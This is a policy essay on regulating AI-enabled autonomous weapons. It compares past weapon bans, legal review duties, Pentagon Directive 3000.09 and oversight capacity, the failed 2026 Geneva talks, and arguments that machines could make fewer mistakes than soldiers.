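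Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, helped persuade Henry Kissinger, a Harvard friend who was Nixon's national security adviser, that biological weapons were against American interests. Meselson told the story at 94 in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. In 1963, while consulting for the government, he visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, where an officer told him that anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson concluded that the United States should want no such weapon to exist, because it could afford expensive ways to destroy cities and most other countries could not. He later made this case to Kissinger in several papers and gave him *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, which Kissinger passed on to Nixon.

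In his November 25 *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) warned that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He renounced them without asking for anything in return and backed a British proposal for a treaty against them.

### How much the uncertainty mattered

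Officials doubted that biological weapons would work when commanders needed them and that anyone could control them afterwards. The first doubt made it hard to persuade the armed forces to adopt them. Meselson recalled that planners could not calculate how many aircraft to send unless they knew how many germs it takes to infect a person. Researchers had measured this for tularemia, or rabbit fever, by infecting hundreds of volunteers and then treating them, but as far as he knew the Air Force still did not want the weapon.

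His memory may be unreliable on this point. In the interview he doubted that the military had ever standardised a biological weapon, but his 2001 paper says the military standardised tularemia as a lethal agent. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* also describes the programme more favourably, as having "finally reached fruition" when Nixon ended it.

Nixon's warning about epidemics fit smallpox or plague better than it fit the American stockpile, which included the germs that cause anthrax, tularemia, brucellosis and Q fever. None of these four diseases spreads easily from one person to another.

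His other decisions suggest that military usefulness mattered more to him. On the same day, he promised that the United States would never use chemical weapons first, but he kept a stockpile for retaliation. Nerve gas acts within minutes, so it is more useful in battle than a disease that takes several days to cause symptoms. Three months later he also gave up toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. A toxin cannot multiply or start an epidemic, so the official reason did not apply. According to Meselson, Kissinger told him that Nixon cared about only one part of Meselson's paper on toxins, a section about the president's credibility.

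The United States also had nuclear weapons as a substitute for biological ones. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, later recalled the president saying that the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

Meselson's argument about cheap weapons depends on germs working, since it would hardly matter who copied a useless weapon. This is compatible with the doubts about reliability, because a weapon can be too unpredictable for a general planning an offensive but good enough for a small country that wants to threaten a city. Uncertainty about the effects therefore helped to end the programme mainly by making the weapons less useful to a country that already had better ones.

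### The Soviet programme after the 1972 convention

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. At about the same time, the Soviet government secretly began a much more ambitious biological weapons programme. Critics of unilateral restraint can fairly cite this as a case where one side disarmed and the other cheated.

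*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the Soviet program back to about 1928. By the late 1960s it was doing so badly that military leaders considered closing it, according to one of its scientists. It recovered because Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist, and Yefim Smirnov, a general, promoted genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war. Nearly 50 institutes and factories eventually worked on the weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military sites, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

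The convention did not provide for inspections, and other countries found it very hard to prove that the Soviet Union was cheating. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Meselson found this explanation plausible until he led a team to the city in the 1990s and traced the deaths to the plant. The full size of the programme became clear only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention, but senior Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have denied this.

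Former programme officials said the Soviets had believed the American renunciation was a hoax. The United States did not fully keep its word either. A Senate investigation in 1975 found that the CIA had violated Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax.

The Soviet programme is strong evidence against relying on a treaty that nobody can check, but weaker evidence that Nixon made a mistake. A secret Soviet decree in 1967 reportedly cited American work as a reason to expand chemical and biological preparations, so continuing the American programme would probably not have discouraged the Soviet one. American nuclear weapons could also deter a biological attack whether or not the Soviet Union cheated. A country that gave up AI weapons might not have that protection. If jamming disabled its piloted drones while the enemy's autonomous ones kept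 flying, it could lose battles too small for a nuclear threat to be believable.

### Weather modification and blinding lasers

Between 1967 and 1972, American aircrews flew about 2,600 cloud-seeding missions over Laos and neighbouring countries to try to lengthen the rainy season and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. Military analysts guessed that rainfall rose by up to 30% in some places, but they could not know how much rain would have fallen anyway.

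After the operation became public, the United States and the Soviet Union drafted a convention that countries began signing in 1977. It bans hostile changes to the environment that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". The convention comes closer than Nixon's decision to banning something nobody understood, since it covers artificial earthquakes and steered hurricanes, which no government knew how to produce. For the same reason, governments gave up almost nothing by signing it. The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months or about a season, so the convention might still allow an army to cause a brief local rainstorm.

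The effects of blinding lasers were much better understood. The eye focuses a laser beam onto the retina, so even a fairly weak beam can destroy someone's sight from a long way off. By 1995 the United States was developing several lasers that could do this, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. In October of that year, governments agreed on a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The International Committee of the Red Cross had argued mainly that blinding soldiers for life was cruel and unnecessary. Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily.

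The protocol belongs to the same UN convention under which governments held talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2026, and campaigners often cite it as a precedent. It shows that governments can ban a weapon before armies use it widely. But it gives much stronger support to the argument that letting a machine choose whom to kill is wrong in itself than to the argument that nobody understands the machine.

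### Mines and cluster munitions

Armies had laid anti-personnel mines for decades before 122 countries signed a ban in Ottawa in December 1997. By then, doctors and clearance teams had recorded a vast number of deaths and amputations. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that at least 58 countries and territories are still contaminated, some with explosives from the world wars. Governments likewise agreed to ban cluster munitions only in 2008, after American aircraft had dropped enormous numbers of them on Laos in the 1960s and 1970s and M85 submunitions had failed in Lebanon.

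The mine treaty suggests that knowing the harm a weapon does is not enough to sustain a ban. The harm done by mines is especially well known, but five members gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) dates the notices from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to June 27, Finland's to July 10 and Poland's to August 20. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The last exit, Poland's, took effect on February 20, 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025.

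These governments had changed their minds about the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty, but they had not found mines to be safer than they had thought. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

It is unclear how much the mines will help them. According to an analysis on ReliefWeb, the withdrawals serve mostly to show determination, and the mines may harm the countries' own citizens more than an invader. Civilians made up 85% of recorded mine casualties in 2023. But *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) describes mines as shaping the battlefield in Ukraine. A government that fears invasion may not want to wait for better evidence.

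The treaty's rules also gave these countries a reason to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the country is at war by then, it has to wait until the war ends. Ukraine, which ratified the treaty in 2005, therefore cannot leave now. It says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say this is not allowed. A ban on AI weapons with the same rule would give a threatened country a similar reason to withdraw before any fighting started.

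About 160 countries remain in the mine ban, but most of them do not face a much larger army across their border.

### How AI weapons compare

| Weapon | Military value when governments gave it up | Substitute | Main source of stigma | Routine international inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Nuclear weapons | Horror of disease | None |
| Environmental modification | Slight | Bombing supply routes | Fear of lasting damage to nature | None |
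| Blinding lasers | Modest | Guns and dazzling lasers | Cruelty to soldiers | None |
| Anti-personnel mines | Modest for most members | Anti-vehicle mines, artillery | Civilian deaths and injuries | None |

AI weapons have much more military value than most of these weapons did. Kateryna Bondar roughly estimates that automatic guidance makes drone attacks in Ukraine several times more likely to succeed. Uncertainty about the result also deters commanders less, because they can send another cheap drone if one misses, whereas a cloud of anthrax might drift back over their own troops.

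Some applications of AI are far less useful to an army. Few governments would say they want software to launch nuclear weapons by itself, or drones that pick out people by ethnic group. Armies would give up little if those uses were banned, so such bans have better prospects than a ban on all AI weapons.

Armies have partial substitutes for autonomy. Fibre-optic drones resist jamming, but the cable limits their range and each drone still needs its own operator. Those limits may be acceptable for attacking one truck a few kilometres away, but such drones don't help an army that has to stop hundreds of incoming drones at once.

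Autonomous weapons carry less stigma than biological weapons did. Meselson thought that widespread abhorrence of disease as a weapon reinforced the 1969 US decision to give biological weapons up. Many people also find it repugnant for a machine to decide to kill someone, but an autonomous drone can look exactly like a piloted one, and it is hard for people to condemn its use if they don't know about it. Seven weeks passed between the strike in Zaporizhzhia and the newspaper investigation that described the drone as choosing its own target.

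The agreements in the table evidently did not need inspections, probably because a country that cheated would have gained little. Governments wanted more assurance about chemical weapons, which armies had used on a huge scale in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has strict inspection rules, and Meselson counted nearly 700 inspections in its first three years. Governments would probably want at least as much assurance about AI weapons, but inspections would be harder. Inspectors can count gas shells and watch workers destroy them, but once they have left, a drone's owner could install software that lets the drone choose targets.

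Meselson's argument about cheap weapons applies to some AI weapons. A country with expensive aircraft and missiles gains little from a world in which anyone can kill thousands of people with cheap drones. It is too late for this argument to prevent autonomous drones, since Russia and probably Ukraine have already used them. It applies better to weapons that nobody has yet made to work, such as the shipping container full of tiny drones that hunt people, which Stuart Russell has described.

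## What governments must establish before fielding a weapon

No treaty bans AI weapons as a class, but the law of war already requires officials to check whether a new weapon is lawful and commanders to judge what each attack will do. Neither is possible without predicting how the weapon will behave. The law does not specify how reliable the prediction must be. American policy is more detailed, but it gives no figure either.

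### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a country that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty begins long before the weapon is fielded. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

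Reviewers consider how an army would normally use the weapon. For a drone that selects targets, they need to know what its sensors detect, what kinds of object trigger an attack, and how it behaves where the army expects to use it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), concludes that the weapon must be "understandable, predictable and explainable", because reviewers could not otherwise anticipate what it would do. The paper quotes a 2021 draft from UN talks that calls for "a full understanding" of a weapon's capabilities and limitations, but only "sufficient confidence" about its effects. No weapon's builders fully understand it, so "sufficient confidence" is the more realistic standard.

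A change that affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets requires a new review. If an army replaced the recognition software in 20 types of drone every month, its lawyers would have to complete 240 reviews a year. They could save time by approving a range of updates in advance, but they would then have to predict the behavior of software that does not yet exist.

Countries review their own weapons and do not have to publish the results. Russia belongs to the protocol and so should have reviewed the autonomous Molniya, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did. Reviewers also do not have to consider every way someone might misuse a weapon, so a drone could pass its review and still be well suited to assassinations or a coup.

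### Weapons that nobody can aim

Armies may not use a weapon that they cannot direct at a specific military target, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. This rule is customary law and binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty. A bomb carried by a drifting balloon would break it, since the people who released the bomb could not know where it would land.

The ICRC applies the ban to autonomous weapons whose output users cannot understand, predict or explain. It says using one would be "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC worries especially about weapons that keep learning after launch, and about swarms whose members react to each other in ways nobody designed. A commander might know only how likely such a swarm is to act in a given way, and the ICRC doubts that this is enough.

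That part of the argument seems too strong, because commanders have always worked with probabilities. A gunner may know that half the shells will land within 100 metres of the aim point but not where any one shell will land, and artillery is still legal. A better objection to a learning swarm is that nobody has reliable probabilities for it. The gunner's figure, by contrast, comes from many firings of the same gun, and an enemy cannot change it by painting a tractor.

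Predicting what a weapon will do also matters more to this rule than explaining why it does it. If a recogniser has consistently picked out warships on the open sea, a crew can direct it at warships even if no engineer can say why it labels one shape a frigate. Most current recognisers have fixed settings, so the ICRC's concern about weapons that change after launch applies to few of them.

The ban on indiscriminate weapons does not set a maximum failure rate, so it is hard to apply to a weapon that usually works. Even after many M85 bomblets failed in Lebanon, governments never agreed that the general ban covered cluster munitions. Those that wanted to outlaw them negotiated a separate treaty, and many countries outside it still treat them as lawful. Whoever orders a weapon nevertheless has to choose an acceptable failure rate. The Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* discusses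 uncertainty in targeting partly to help the officials who set performance requirements for designers.

### What a commander has to foresee

An army can still use a lawful weapon unlawfully. Commanders must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, where "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. They must do what they can to verify that a target is military and to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes clear that they were wrong about either, they must do what they can to call off the attack.

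A pilot usually makes these judgements about one target at a time, but someone who sends a drone to search for targets does not know which ones it will find. The ICRC therefore argues that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. Sending a drone after troop carriers would count as an indiscriminate attack if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it, or did not know what else might trigger it.

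Even if no civilians were in the area of Ukraine's reported test near Bakhmut, the drones could have encountered a soldier trying to surrender, whom the law also protects. This is why the ICRC thinks it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to use autonomous weapons against people lawfully.

A larger area or a longer mission makes the assessment harder. If civilians are equally likely to turn up anywhere and at any time, a drone that searches 20 square kilometres for three hours is 60 times as exposed to them as one that searches 2 square kilometres for half an hour. The ICRC wants limits on area, duration and number of strikes so that commanders have fewer possibilities to consider.

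When commanders have a feasible choice of weapons, they must also choose the one that best protects civilians. If a piloted drone would work and let someone stop the attack, the ICRC thinks the law may require it. But a piloted drone is not feasible if the enemy is jamming its radio link and the target is beyond the reach of a fibre-optic cable. Armies most want autonomous drones in these conditions, where the duty does the least to restrict them.

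### Proposals for a clearer standard

Lawyers sometimes discuss autonomous weapons by imagining a finished machine that obeys the law of war perfectly. In *Autonomy and uncertainty*, Bhuta and Pantazopoulos (2016) point out that a lawyer can then only reply, "If what the programmers and engineers claim is true, then …". They want lawyers to ask first what the law requires of a weapon's design, testing and authorisation.

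Bhuta and Pantazopoulos think much of the debate is about uncertainty. People disagree about what autonomy means, do not know how quickly weapons will acquire it, and cannot predict how software will behave in unstructured, rapidly changing surroundings. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos propose borrowing principles from international environmental law, and believe states could already consider these principles in an Article 36 review.

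Environmental lawyers have long dealt with projects whose effects nobody can fully predict. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river. It held that a country must assess in advance any project that may seriously harm a neighbour's environment, and monitor the effects once the project is running. For a weapon, the equivalent would be a written assessment before fielding and a count of failures afterwards, which Britain did not keep for the M85 in Iraq.

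Environmental law also includes versions of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of proof of harm is not enough reason to go ahead. This differs from the duty to take precautions in attack, which applies to an army that has already decided to fight. Governments have not generally accepted environmental principles as part of weapons review, and these principles would be hard to enforce because Ukraine cannot examine the software in a Russian drone until it recovers one, whereas Argentina could take samples from the river.

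The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommendations call for a new treaty banning weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest. "Sufficiently" leaves open how much understanding is enough, as does "some adequate standard" in the argument for waiting. The 2026 paper narrows the question slightly by requiring that a user can be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate. A court could apply that test to a commander who ignored a known fault, but it would be less help to an engineer deciding whether 300 clean trials are enough.

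Some rules reduce the need for prediction. In 1907 governments agreed that anchored sea mines must become harmless if they break loose, and that unanchored ones must do so within an hour of leaving their user's control. Nobody had to predict which ship a drifting mine would meet. A treaty could similarly require a drone to disarm itself after a set time or if it leaves a set area.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomy

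The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Anderson and Waxman's *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* traces the start of the high-profile public debate to the first version. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every attack.

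Testers must check the weapon's hardware and software, then try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Designers must also reduce the probability and consequences of failures. The weapon needs more testing if machine learning later changes how it operates.

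These requirements address many of the known ways AI weapons fail, but unlike the Pentagon's 1968 limits for nuclear weapons, they do not set a maximum failure rate.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

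| Weapon | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only targets an operator has selected | No |
| Supervised gun that defends a ship or base against incoming missiles | No |
| Supervised weapon that protects an uncrewed vehicle from attacking drones | No |
| Autonomous jammer that disables equipment without physical force | No |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks vehicles by itself | Yes |

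Exempting defences that armies have used for decades makes sense, but these weapons still have to meet the testing requirements, because long use does not make them safe. A Patriot battery defending a base would probably qualify for the exemption, and Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003.

The directive covers weapons, so a program such as Maven that only proposes targets does not need senior review. The ICRC's paper also leaves out decision-support systems, but commanders who use them still have a duty to verify targets. If better checks could have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, that duty was the relevant rule, and the directive would have added little.

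The directive's definitions were still under discussion in July 2026, when Just Security argued for an update rather than an overhaul. A directive is only department policy, so the defence secretary can change it without asking Congress. The board that Hegseth set up in January can waive requirements that are not in statute, which seem to include the senior reviews.

A law passed in December 2023 requires the department to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Another, passed a year later, requires the department to report annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Members of Congress can object to what they learn, but neither law requires a weapon to pass a test. To make the senior reviews compulsory, Congress would have to write them into a law such as the annual defence bill.

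### Whether the Pentagon can carry out its own checks

In 1983 Congress created an operational test office inside the Pentagon to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The armed services run most tests themselves, so the cut did not necessarily reduce the number of tests. But it left fewer people with no stake in a programme's success to check the results.

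The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended in December 2025 that the Pentagon update its policies on weapons testing, partly to involve testers earlier. This could matter a great deal for AI weapons, because testers could ask for pictures of snow before engineers train an image-recognition system, when they may otherwise discover only after training that it fails in snow.

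GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. As of February, the department had reported 378 uses of AI, including automatic target recognition and AI agents, but the total is not a count of weapons. GAO treats safety and speed as compatible, arguing that troops will adopt AI faster if they can be confident in it.

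Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office running the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February. That is one person for every 126 reported uses, and a full staff would still have had one for every 38. These ratios exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the office mainly provides guidance that the services and agencies are supposed to apply.

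Those services and agencies also had trouble coordinating. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that GAO found the council where they discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. During the gap, the Air Force was setting up its own oversight and struggled to learn what other parts of the department were doing. The council has since resumed meeting, and the Pentagon has accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staff shortage.

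GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. In four cases, officials said that none of the project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Ten projects are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole department. Even if GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. A project could also have sound safety requirements under another name. But it is still a bad sign when officials don't know whether anyone will monitor a system, because monitoring is how an army would notice that conditions had changed.

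The programme's purpose has also shifted. Under Hegseth's January strategy, Responsible AI means using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This definition concerns the supplier's terms more than the model's reliability. In August 2025 the department moved its chief AI office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering. The office now has less direct access to the top of the department and reports to someone whose main job is to develop new technology.

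Hegseth also wants faster approval of weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the department's lengthy process for buying and fielding them. When approval is slow, troops without these defences may die while officials deliberate. Quick approval may carry little risk for a jammer or a net, but a gun that fires by itself near an airport needs more care.

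### The Geneva review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, which makes agreement unlikely even when nearly all of them are willing. If each member independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, there would be only about a 28% chance that all of them accepted it (0.99¹²⁸).

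A review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft binding protocol in 2027. According to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. The proposals seemed to have wide support, since 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on October 29.

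Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the talks. Over the rest of the week, supporters of a treaty repeatedly weakened their text to win over Russia and the United States, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by 3:30 they had been removed. The talks ended just before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

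Members agreed that a group of government experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that they won't decide whether the instrument will be binding until the group finishes drafting it. The group's previous task was to formulate "elements of an instrument", so the new mandate is a small advance. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules.

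The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited its own earlier paper, which said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests. Løvold writes that the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said in the corridors that Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. This account of the Russian position is less certain than the published text, because Løvold is openly critical of the outcome and much of the bargaining was private.

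Russia is right that existing law applies. But if that law already forbids weapons whose effects nobody can predict, a treaty repeating the ban would take nothing away from Russia. Governments would give something up only if the treaty specified how predictable a weapon must be, or limited where and how long it could operate. Caution about such details is reasonable, since new technology could soon make the definitions useless. That is a reason to include a way of updating the rules, but it does not explain why Russia refused to negotiate at all.

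The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. They could avoid the convention's consensus rule by writing a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined either of those two treaties.

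## The alternatives to building AI weapons

An army without AI weapons still fights with soldiers, artillery and piloted drones, which also kill people by mistake. It may also face an enemy that has AI weapons. For these reasons, supporters of building them argue that governments should not wait for a full understanding of the dangers.

### The comparison with soldiers

The best-known defender of the comparison with soldiers is Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist. His argument can be set out in four steps:

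1. Soldiers with today's weapons kill many people they should not.
2. AI weapons could kill fewer, at least in some kinds of fighting.
3. A government may use a weapon that endangers civilians less than what it replaces, even if the weapon sometimes fails.
4. So a government may use AI weapons in those kinds of fighting.

If this is right, nobody has to understand AI weapons fully. An army only needs good evidence that they are safer than the alternative.

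Few people deny that soldiers make terrible mistakes. Even a critical commentary, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), credits a defender of autonomous weapons with recognizing that soldiers are flawed. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. He approved fire on the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all pointed to an approaching enemy.

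Ramos nevertheless objects that soldiers can make judgements that machines cannot. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier can use context to decide which. Arkin replies that a machine doesn't need all of a person's moral abilities if an army gives it only narrow tasks. His examples include guarding the edge of a demilitarised zone and clearing rooms, but clearing rooms is the kind of close combat that Ramos thinks machines should stay out of.

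Arkin's 2013 essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* gives several reasons to expect machines to do better than soldiers. A robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine data from many sensors faster than a person can. But Arkin had tested his own software only in simulation, and he expected robots to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily". He also supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

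The American government has made a similar case at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) lists five ways to protect civilians:

- weapons that destroy or disable themselves
- software that spots civilians
- better predictions of an attack's effects
- automated targeting
- machines that reduce the need to return fire at once

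A later United States statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), adds that taking such opportunities can matter as much as limiting the risks.

Most of these benefits do not depend on letting a weapon choose its own targets. The 2018 paper cites the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. People chose that target, so the case supports better guidance rather than autonomy. The point about returning fire is stronger, because if a robot walks into an ambush ahead of a patrol, the soldiers behind it have more time to find out who is shooting and who lives nearby.

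### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, according to *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* in the Los Angeles Times.

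The ship's combat system, Aegis, had collected accurate data, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). A sailor reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship, although the sailor's own screen showed correctly that it was climbing. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking his own screen. The captain then had less than a minute to decide whether to fire. A medical team suggested that the sailor's mistake was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress reject information that contradicts what they expect.

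Arkin uses the case to argue that a machine need not make this kind of mistake. Software that reads the altitude directly would not mistake a climb for a descent. The Cove's *10 Lessons Learnt*, an Australian Army article, suggests that Aegis might have classed the airliner as friendly if the crew had used its automatic mode.

It is less clear whether a machine would have held its fire. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the false altitude report decided the matter, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and did not answer warnings. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the report might have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, software using the crew's criteria for a hostile aircraft could have fired too. In 2003, similarly broad criteria led a Patriot battery's software to mistake a British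 Tornado for a missile.

The investigation also contradicts the account by Kahn and colleagues, who wrote that the crew had rejected the system's correct identification of a civilian aircraft. Crowe noted that Aegis was never meant to identify aircraft types and that people had to do this themselves.

The designers were partly to blame. The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended improving them. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the accident partly to a development process that gave sailors too little say in the software they would use. Better screens might have prevented the shootdown without letting a machine decide whether to fire. Ramos similarly thinks AI that flagged contradictions in his information might have helped him avoid his own mistake.

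### Tolerated failure levels

If a weapon is allowed to fail sometimes, someone has to decide how often. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, base their answer on the engineering idea of a "tolerance level". A bridge, for example, might be designed for vehicles of up to five tons and temperatures from −20 to 50°C. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money that people needed elsewhere.

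The tolerance level for a medicine is a rate. Suppose regulators allow a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in 1 in 1,000 patients. One hallucinating patient does not show that the drug exceeds that rate, so regulators have to count cases across many patients. An AI weapon would need the same kind of count. Engineers would be to blame if they built it below the required standard, commanders if they used it outside the approved conditions, and governments if they set no standard at all.

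Unlike patients, civilians in an enemy country have not agreed to the risk. AI weapons also seem to shift danger from soldiers to these civilians. Simpson and Müller reply that the civilians already face a risk from human soldiers. If AI weapons reduce that risk, the civilians benefit, much as villagers benefit from a dam that could burst but prevents worse floods.

Simpson and Müller test this with an example in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11, but unfairly makes one million people five times as likely to die. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, which leaves 10 expected deaths and makes nobody worse off. They think AI weapons could be like the second policy, with soldiers gaining most and civilians gaining something.

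They therefore set two conditions. The weapons must put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. The second condition is stricter, so even if the weapons met the first, an army arguably could not leave out a human check that would catch many more errors with few drawbacks. They conclude that governments should regulate AI weapons rather than ban them, and license them only after thorough testing.

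### Problems with comparing averages

An AI weapon can make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average and still cause a disaster that soldiers would not. Suppose an army makes 10,000 attacks a year and its crews hit the wrong target in 100 of them. An AI weapon would normally hit the wrong target in 50, but a faulty update might raise that to 5,000 in one year. If the chance of such a year is 1 in 200, the weapon would average about 75 wrong attacks a year, fewer than the crews, but at 1 in 50 it would average about 149.

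Ten years of use would probably not show which figure was right, because the army would have a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster under the first figure and an 82% chance under the second.

Defenders can reply that commanders would stop using the weapon long before it made 5,000 mistakes. That is a good reply if someone sees the mistakes, but drones without a radio link may send nothing back. Defenders can also point out that people sometimes fail together, as when many rely on the same faulty database.

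Armies also have not published the data needed to compare crews and software fairly. An army would have to compare them place by place rather than by a single average, because reliability can depend on the environment. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of a rifle that jams more often in a desert than in a forest.

People disagree about what to do without such data. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* proposes that opponents of a ban should have to show that the weapons can obey the laws of war, while supporters of a ban should have to prove their other objections. The first requirement seems fair, because the builders are the ones who can run the tests.

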